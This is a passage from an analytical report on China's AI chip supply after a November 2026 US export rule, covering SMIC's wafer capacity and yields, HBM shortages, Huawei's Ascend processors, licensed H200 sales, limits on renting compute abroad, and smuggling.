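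Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says its 2026 phone chip, which uses the technique for part of the circuit, fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. AI processors are much larger and run much hotter, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack their logic until 2030.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

SMIC doesn't publish its capacity at 7 nm, and outside estimates differ by a factor of more than two. In 2025 SemiAnalysis modelled SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

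Nikkei's sources gave a much lower figure in February 2026. They put China's entire output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). China aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

The two numbers may differ partly because they measure different things. A capacity model estimates how many wafers the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources described output, which is lower if some machines are still being set up. But Nikkei's figure also includes companies other than SMIC, which makes the gap harder to explain. No public factory records support either number.

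SMIC's quarterly results don't settle the question. Its factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 per cent in the second. The Economic Observer reports that SMIC can process about 1.12 million wafers a month. SMIC counts its capacity in 200-millimetre wafers, and a 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 60,000 of the larger wafers a month would take up 12 per cent of its capacity, and 20,000 would take up 4 per cent. Most of SMIC's business is in older types of chip, such as power-management chips.

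### From wafers to finished processors

The number of AI processors that SMIC's wafers could yield in a year follows from a short calculation:

processors per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor × share that survive packaging

Huawei's current AI processor, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, by Epoch AI's estimate. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 of these dies, excluding incomplete ones at the edge.

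Yield, the share of dies that work, is the least certain number. Defects are scattered over the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 per cent of those chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would. The same defect rate gives a yield of about 35 per cent at 400 square millimetres and 18 per cent at 665, the size of the dies in Huawei's older 910C.

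The 70 per cent is an assumption, but some evidence suggests that SMIC's yields on large dies are poor. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon miss their targets, because they are defective, too slow or need the wrong voltage. Some of the rejects can still go into cheaper products. A person in the AI chip supply chain told the Economic Observer that small chips at SMIC's advanced nodes now have nearly ideal yields, while large AI dies will need more time.

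The low case below combines Nikkei's upper limit for output with Cambricon's yield. The high case combines SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for 2026 with a yield of 50 per cent. All three cases assume that half of the wafers go to AI processors and that 80 per cent of processors survive packaging, the rate Epoch AI uses for Huawei's earlier chips.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
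| Wafers a month for AI processors | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Yield | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Good dies a year | 3.4 million | 12.0 million | 25.7 million |
| Two-die processors a year | 1.4 million | 4.8 million | 10.3 million |

The high result is more than seven times the low one. Capacity accounts for a factor of 3 and yield for a factor of 2.5. If the low case used dies as large as the 910C's, its total would fall to about 770,000 at the same yield.

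The assumption that half the wafers go to AI processors is rough, but phones also need a large share. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. At a yield of 70 per cent, making 40 million phone chips a year, each 137 square millimetres, would take more than 10,000 wafers a month, half of all the wafers in the low case.

Actual output seems closer to the low case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, which matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. About 1.07 million of them are 950s, which would take roughly 4,500 wafers a month to make at a 35 per cent yield, or 7,800 at 20 per cent. The other 430,000 are 910Cs, some of which may still contain dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

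This doesn't prove that SMIC's capacity is as small as Nikkei's sources say. Huawei also needs memory for every processor, and Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do. If so, SMIC could make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use.

### The queue behind Huawei

SMIC may not have spare wafers for a newcomer, even if it has them for Huawei. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it towards Huawei. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips.

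Cambricon is one of the strongest competitors for SMIC's wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Cambricon wanted to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025. At a yield of 20 per cent, it would need many more wafers than Huawei to make the same number of working chips. The Economic Observer's supply-chain source expects Huawei to account for most Chinese AI chips delivered in 2027, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head.

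Those companies will find little spare capacity in the near future. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese industry publication ICTIME, told the Economic Observer that customers had already secured nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Lin expects substantial new capacity only in the second half.

A designer moving from TSMC also has to redo its chip's layout for SMIC's process. An unnamed product director at a Shenzhen chip company said that redoing the layout, waiting for a trial batch and getting customers to approve the new chip often take months. A large processor commonly takes a year or more, so the director may have been thinking of smaller chips.

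Trial wafers, which a new customer needs before it can order in volume, may be especially hard to get. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the company had slowed its engineering and research runs in the third quarter to make room for customers' urgent orders. Foundries usually keep about 5 per cent of capacity for such runs, according to a person in the industry. A designer that starts moving a large processor to SMIC in December 2026 might finish the layout in late 2027 and then wait months for wafers, so it probably couldn't sell many chips before 2028.

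Chips designed for TSMC's newest processes would also be larger if SMIC made them. SMIC's N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's 3 nm process, so a phone processor like Xiaomi's O1 would take up about twice the area and use more energy. Moving a design from TSMC's 7 nm process is easier because N+3 is at least as dense.

Some designers can stay with TSMC. ASR Microelectronics, which makes wireless communication chips, told investors on November 19 that TSMC could continue making its 12 nm chips because BIS had already classified them. SigmaStar, which makes video-surveillance chips, made a similar statement four days later. AI processors are less likely to get a favourable classification, so their designers have more reason to wait for capacity at SMIC.

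TSMC's remaining offer of 28 nm and 40 nm processes does little for Chinese chip designers, because Chinese foundries already make 28 nm chips. *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027* (Liang) names SMIC, HLMC and Nexchip among the companies expanding 28 nm capacity. At that node, a Chinese factory even has an advantage for AI designers, who can have HBM or stacked memory attached to their chips, which TSMC's terms rule out.

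TSMC's offer is more useful for ordinary chips, because China's older production lines are full too. The foundry group Hua Hong ran at 102.9 per cent of its nominal capacity in the third quarter, and its chairman, Bai Peng, said it couldn't fulfil at least half of its orders. Hua Hong has also reportedly started 7 nm production, but heise online expected only enough working chips for small-scale production at first.

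### The shortage of HBM

A designer that gets wafers from SMIC still needs memory fast enough for an AI processor. Lin told the Economic Observer that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most serious bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, ahead of advanced manufacturing.

Chinese companies prepared for this by stockpiling about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It also assumes that Huawei gets some smuggled HBM, but calls its estimate of the amount highly speculative.

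CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to replace foreign supplies of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes about a tenth as much. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best from South Korea and the United States.

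Most of the 2026 increase will come too late for processors finished that year. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the processor that uses it, so wafers that CXMT starts in December 2026 would go into processors finished in about May 2027. It estimates that Chinese HBM was enough for about 240,000 Ascend processors in 2026. At four stacks each, that is about 960,000 stacks, less than a tenth of the number in the old stockpile.

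Huawei designed its current processor around the shortage, and sells it in two versions with the same logic dies.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Probably similar to phone and laptop memory | HBM-class |
| Capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Intended use | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
| Estimated units in 2026 | 750,000 | 320,000 |

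The 950PR can do without HBM because reading prompts takes less bandwidth. CXMT already makes suitable memory in large amounts. It began mass production on a new generation of its memory process in September, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). That should help Huawei make processors like the 950PR, though it won't relieve the shortage of HBM.

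Other designers will compete for CXMT's HBM as well as SMIC's wafers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028. If that is right, CXMT's other customers together had enough HBM in 2026 for fewer than 100,000 processors of the 950DT's size. Packaging is less of a problem because China has a large packaging industry. Its biggest packaging company, JCET, raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mainly to expand advanced packaging.

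### Large clusters of weaker chips

Huawei's best processor is far weaker than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth that of the B300. The 950 also has less peak computing power than Huawei's 910C. The 910C can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, compared with about 8,000 for the 950.

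The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calls this an "apparent regression". Epoch AI suggests that Huawei probably cut the area of its logic dies by 40 per cent because SMIC has trouble making large ones. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies. In the yield model above, a wafer gives about 50 good dies at 400 square millimetres but only 14 at 665, so using smaller dies makes sense even though each processor is weaker.

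Huawei makes up for weak processors by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks with optical cables, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 processors in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,230 TB/s | about 576 TB/s |
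| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's system is rated at about 1.7 times the speed of Nvidia's and has twice the memory bandwidth, but it draws almost four times as much power. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. A Chinese operator with cheap electricity and no access to Nvidia's system may accept the higher energy use.

Huawei planned to start shipping a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the end of 2026. It connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, with a combined peak speed equal to that of about 4,100 H100s. In the NVL72, every processor can exchange data with every other at full speed. The SuperPoD can't do this across thousands of processors, so messages between distant ones pass through shared connections that may be congested. Software therefore has to place tasks that communicate often on nearby processors. The system suits some mixture-of-experts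 models, because an operator can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between them are small.

Systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 don't solve the manufacturing problem, because Huawei has to use more of its scarcest parts to match a rival's rack. One CloudMatrix 384 contains 768 large logic dies and 49 terabytes of HBM.

Software also determines how much of the peak speed an operator gets. Epoch AI describes Huawei's software, CANN, as far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and says the Chinese AI company DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Chinese companies have since made progress. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure for its V4 model runs on Ascend processors. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on November 19 that the company was training its next Qwen model on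 chips from T-Head.

### Beijing's measures

The Chinese government supports domestic AI chips mainly by making sure they have buyers. According to TrendForce, it has reportedly ordered all state-backed data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. According to the consultancy ChoZan's article *China AI Chips*, the industry ministry also added domestic AI chips to the official procurement list for the first time, allowing public bodies to buy processors from Huawei and Cambricon.

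The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which offsets much of the cost of the extra power these chips need. The following month, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines where no suitable Chinese machines existed.

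These policies increase demand faster than supply. The order to state-backed data centres came when SMIC was already short of advanced capacity, and TrendForce suggests that the policy may be backfiring. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the Ascend 950PR rose about 20 per cent after demand from Chinese cloud companies grew.

### Does losing TSMC make China self-sufficient sooner?

Some observers expect US restrictions to strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. A designer that loses TSMC has to spend its money in China. SMIC can use the revenue to expand, and its engineers learn to reduce defects as they make more chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes industry observers who say the move to domestic chips has become irreversible whatever Washington does.

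SMIC's accounts support the first part of this argument. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 per cent from China, and net profit rose 123.4 per cent from a year earlier. James says that US sanctions gave SMIC a captive market for AI chips and that the company has been raising prices. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a similar boom across the industry.

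The orders affected by the November rule could add a lot more. Chinese customers accounted for 5 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 8 per cent a year earlier. If TSMC's total revenue was at least the $33 billion it reported for the same quarter of 2025, Chinese customers spent at least $1.65 billion at TSMC, more than half of SMIC's revenue. Part of that money went on older nodes that they can still use.

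But SMIC's factories were full before those orders became available, so it can accept them only by turning away other customers or adding machines. Zhao said popular machines take 16 to 24 months to arrive, and the scarcest ones longer. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because deliveries were late. Earning more won't help SMIC expand much faster if it can't spend the money it has already set aside for machines.

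The shortage of machines comes from foundries around the world expanding at once as well as from export controls, which make it worse at the advanced nodes. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, says Chinese foundries have shown they can fill their factories and earn money on older processes, but remain behind in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced nodes. In another article, Epoch AI names the controls on chipmaking equipment and weak software as the two main obstacles to China overtaking the West in computing power.

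Huawei's record output in 2025 is poor evidence of self-sufficiency. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips that year, but many used TSMC dies and Korean memory.

The output for 2026 is a better test, and it partly supports both sides. Huawei's total rose to about 1.5 million, and SMIC made the dies for at least two-thirds of them. That is more than Huawei seemed to expect in 2025, when it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. SMIC has therefore replaced much of what Huawei lost at TSMC. IDC's count also shows the progress of Chinese suppliers, with Nvidia supplying only 34 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

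However, China doesn't seem to have reached the most ambitious targets. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 on plans to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026, double SMIC's 7 nm capacity and open three factories for Huawei's chips. Huawei's output less than doubled. The total computing power of the processors it made grew even less, because most of them in 2026 were 950s, which are less powerful than the 910Cs that made up most of its 2025 output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

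SemiAnalysis's forecasts for SMIC also look high in comparison. 3DTested, which seems to be copying a Tom's Hardware article, cites a SemiAnalysis forecast of up to 1.2 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2025. That would have been enough for 600,000 910Cs, but Huawei made only about 800,000 processors of all kinds in the whole year. Either SMIC made fewer dies than SemiAnalysis expected, or Huawei lacked the memory to use them.

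The argument for faster self-sufficiency is stronger in the long term. Guaranteed demand gives Chinese toolmakers and memory companies a reason to invest, and CXMT's planned expansion could remove much of the HBM shortage by 2030. Li reports a forecast that China will meet 66 per cent of its own demand for advanced-node chips by 2035. The November 2026 rule probably adds only a little to this trend, because Huawei, Cambricon and Biren had already lost access to TSMC and state-backed data centres were already under orders to buy Chinese chips.

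The next two years matter more for the designers that lost a foreign foundry in November. Zhao expects wafers to remain very scarce in 2027, and Wu expects China's shortage of computing power to be worst in 2027 and 2028.

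## Buying or renting foreign AI chips instead

A Chinese AI company that can't get enough Chinese-designed processors can try to buy American ones or rent them in another country. Both became much harder in November 2026. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed processors to China, whose government was already holding back most imports, and the rule that halted orders at TSMC also restricted large-scale renting.

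### What Washington licensed

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS set detailed conditions in January. These include a quota tied to US sales, a requirement that buyers screen their own customers, and testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country, which is apparently how it collects its share.

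The policy also covers AMD's MI325X, which performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 20,900, just under the policy's limit of 21,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin processors remain off limits.

Congress has since published licence records showing that companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026), although the Pentagon added some recipients only after BIS had approved their licences.

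Chris McGuire, a former US official, told reporters that this cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. Every application had a diversion risk rating of "low". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought officials were being selective because they had approved about one chip in four. Both can be right, since officials could have cut the quantities without examining the buyers closely.

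The records don't show how many chips China received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries were labeled "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11, 2026.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November for permission to enter mainland China, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and smaller quantities had arrived through intermediaries. Beijing had not approved large imports because it didn't want Chinese companies to become more dependent on American technology.

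The Chinese government hasn't banned the H200 outright. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. This split makes technical sense because the H200's advantages in computing power and software matter most in training.

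The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ended October 25. At a rough market price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have booked other sales in the previous quarter or may still own some of the chips in Hong Kong. Reuters' sources may also have overestimated the stock.

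Kress added that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" these products to China and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia can afford the loss, since its total revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, about 48 times its licensed sales to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as chief executive in November and returned on the 23rd. He faced tighter US controls and more political pressure in both countries, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

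Chinese companies have also ordered large numbers of a weaker product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card has a TPP just under the 4,800 threshold, 3 million of them would match the peak computing power of about 910,000 H100s. They would be less useful in practice, because they use graphics memory instead of HBM and an operator would have to spread each model over more processors. It is unclear how many of the cards Nvidia has delivered.

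### Renting abroad before and after the rule

Renting used to avoid both governments' restrictions, because the chips never entered China. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't import a Blackwell processor could therefore legally use one in Malaysia.

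The November 2026 rule leaves much of that interpretation in place and instead regulates how the chips are moved and used. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if they know it will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Morrison Foerster says this applies even if the owner had no part in the original sale. BIS says it will review applications case by case.

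"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 processors

It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit. Nvidia's B300 performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second on dense data, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The limit is therefore 222 B300s, or just under 28 standard eight-processor servers.

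A company can still do serious work with 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same peak computing power. With 760 processors, the same training run would take about five months. But DeepSeek released V3 in 2024, and developers of today's leading models use far more computing power. They also need processors for failed experiments and for serving users.

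A data centre operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The limit also seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, since the rule refers to aggregate computing power for "companies". If so, ten Chinese start-ups sharing a site equally would each have the equivalent of 76 H100s.

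Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule was published have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence. BIS may take 90 days to decide an application, so an operator that applies in January could reach the deadline without an answer. Operators may also have to worry about earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of those deployments.

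BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. Operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to qualify, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba are obvious beneficiaries, because TikTok and online shops depend on such systems. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since the same processors can rank videos or train a language model, and the chips alone don't show which job a customer is running.

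### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion there "unacceptable". A Malaysian telecoms company that wants 100 H100s for Malaysian hospitals now needs US approval, although its data centre would be far below the 12,000,000 limit.

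The exclusion for US-owned recipients lets American cloud companies equip their data centres in these countries without this licence. The rule therefore favours American operators over local ones, which may make it easier for US officials to check who is using the chips. American companies still can't rent unlimited capacity to Chinese companies, because the separate limit on remote access applies to data centres "wherever located".

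Nvidia may have gone further than the rule requires. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, relays a report that the company has blocked shipments to the region. On November 20, Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised penalties, but acknowledged that he had not briefed his officials. The rule BIS published contains no such ban.

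### Moonshot's cancelled contract

In the week BIS announced the rule, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* cites two unnamed people for this. Radar Digital identifies the chips as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300.

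The number of chips depends on the hourly price and the length of the contract. At $4 an hour per processor, $150 million would rent about 1,400 B300s for three years. Their combined TPP would be about 76 million, more than six times the limit. At the same price, the contract would have had to shrink to about $23 million to stay under the limit.

If Moonshot's supplier did not yet have all the chips in Indonesia, shipping the rest there would have required a licence, unless the operator qualified for the exclusion for American companies. Even if the chips were already installed, the supplier would have needed a licence to give Moonshot remote access to so many of them. The 90-day period would have helped only if Moonshot had begun using more than the permitted amount before the rule was published.

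Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this kind of access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The cancelled contract alone doesn't show that Moonshot has lost all such access. It could still rent below the limit, seek H200s or use Chinese processors. A doubling is plausible, though, because a company with half the computing power needs about twice as long for the same training runs and experiments.

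Moonshot may also have had access to restricted chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report on documents showing a deal for 32 servers. With eight processors each, the servers would hold 256 B300s. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Evidence that the rule has affected larger companies, such as the reported delay to Tencent's Hunyuan model, is weaker.

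### Smuggling

US officials don't license B300s for China, so any that are there probably arrived illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia processors for data centres. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Megaspeed associate Alice Huang reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. In its public statement, the department did not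 allege any wrongdoing by Nvidia, and no official has said how many chips reached China.

The licensing system may have weaknesses of its own. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's applications named two "fake companies", Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspects are fronts for smuggling. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast's remarks don't make clear whether BIS approved sales to either company.

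Prices suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

### Chip controls before Congress

As of December 3, Congress was considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and lawmakers were looking for Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure that might stall by itself can become law as part of it. But negotiators can remove such measures at the end, as they did in December 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

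In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill by Mast that would require licences for certain chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. H200s already need a licence for China, so the bill's main effect would be to limit the president's freedom to relax the policy. It would also let Congress review and block individual sales, much as it can with arms exports.

The committee has also approved the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require advanced chips to be able to verify their location, which could expose a processor that was supposed to be in Singapore but was running in Shenzhen. Lawmakers renewed their calls for the bill after Huang's return to Nvidia, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The bill would do little about renting, because a rented chip stays where the exporter said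 it would be.

In a November 12 letter, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to address smuggling, remote access, and another gap, US-based subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Export controls are a poor fit for this problem because a subsidiary can use chips inside the United States without exporting them.

### What can replace a chip from TSMC

The table compares these sources of chips by peak computing power. The quantities cover different periods and overlap, so adding them together would be misleading.

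| Source | Number of chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2026, as estimated by Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| H200s and MI325Xs that BIS approved for China | 879,868 | At least 880,000 |
| H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might allow | Under 200,000 | Under 200,000 |
| RTX Pro 5500 cards on order | 3 million | Up to 910,000 |
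| Rented chips allowed at one data centre without a licence | Depends on the chip | 760 |

The TSMC route was small by comparison. A Chinese designer's 7 nm data-centre chip was limited in practice to 1,600 TPP, so TSMC would have had to make about 6 million of them to match the H200s in Hong Kong. IDC counted only about 2 million AI chips of all kinds shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so the foundry route can't have supplied anything close to 6 million.

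For an AI developer such as Tencent, an H200 is a better processor than anything a Chinese designer could legally order from TSMC without a licence. The developer could train its models on imported H200s and run inference on Chinese chips, as Beijing prefers. If the suspensions at TSMC and Samsung reduce the supply of Chinese inference chips, it may have to use some of its H200s to serve customers, leaving fewer for training.

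Imported processors can't replace a foundry for Chinese chip designers such as Iluvatar and Enflame, which need their own products manufactured. More H200s in China would take customers away from them. Chinese designers need sales to pay for moving their chips to SMIC, so Beijing has a reason to restrict imports even during a shortage.

The same H200s could make up for lost rentals. By peak speed, 1,400 B300s match roughly 3,000 to 5,000 H200s, depending on numerical precision. Several internet companies have reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each. Moonshot isn't among the companies named as possible buyers, but an allocation of about 5,000 could replace the computing power it lost in Indonesia.

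Beijing could also act much faster than SMIC can expand, because the H200s in Hong Kong are already built and a short journey from the mainland.
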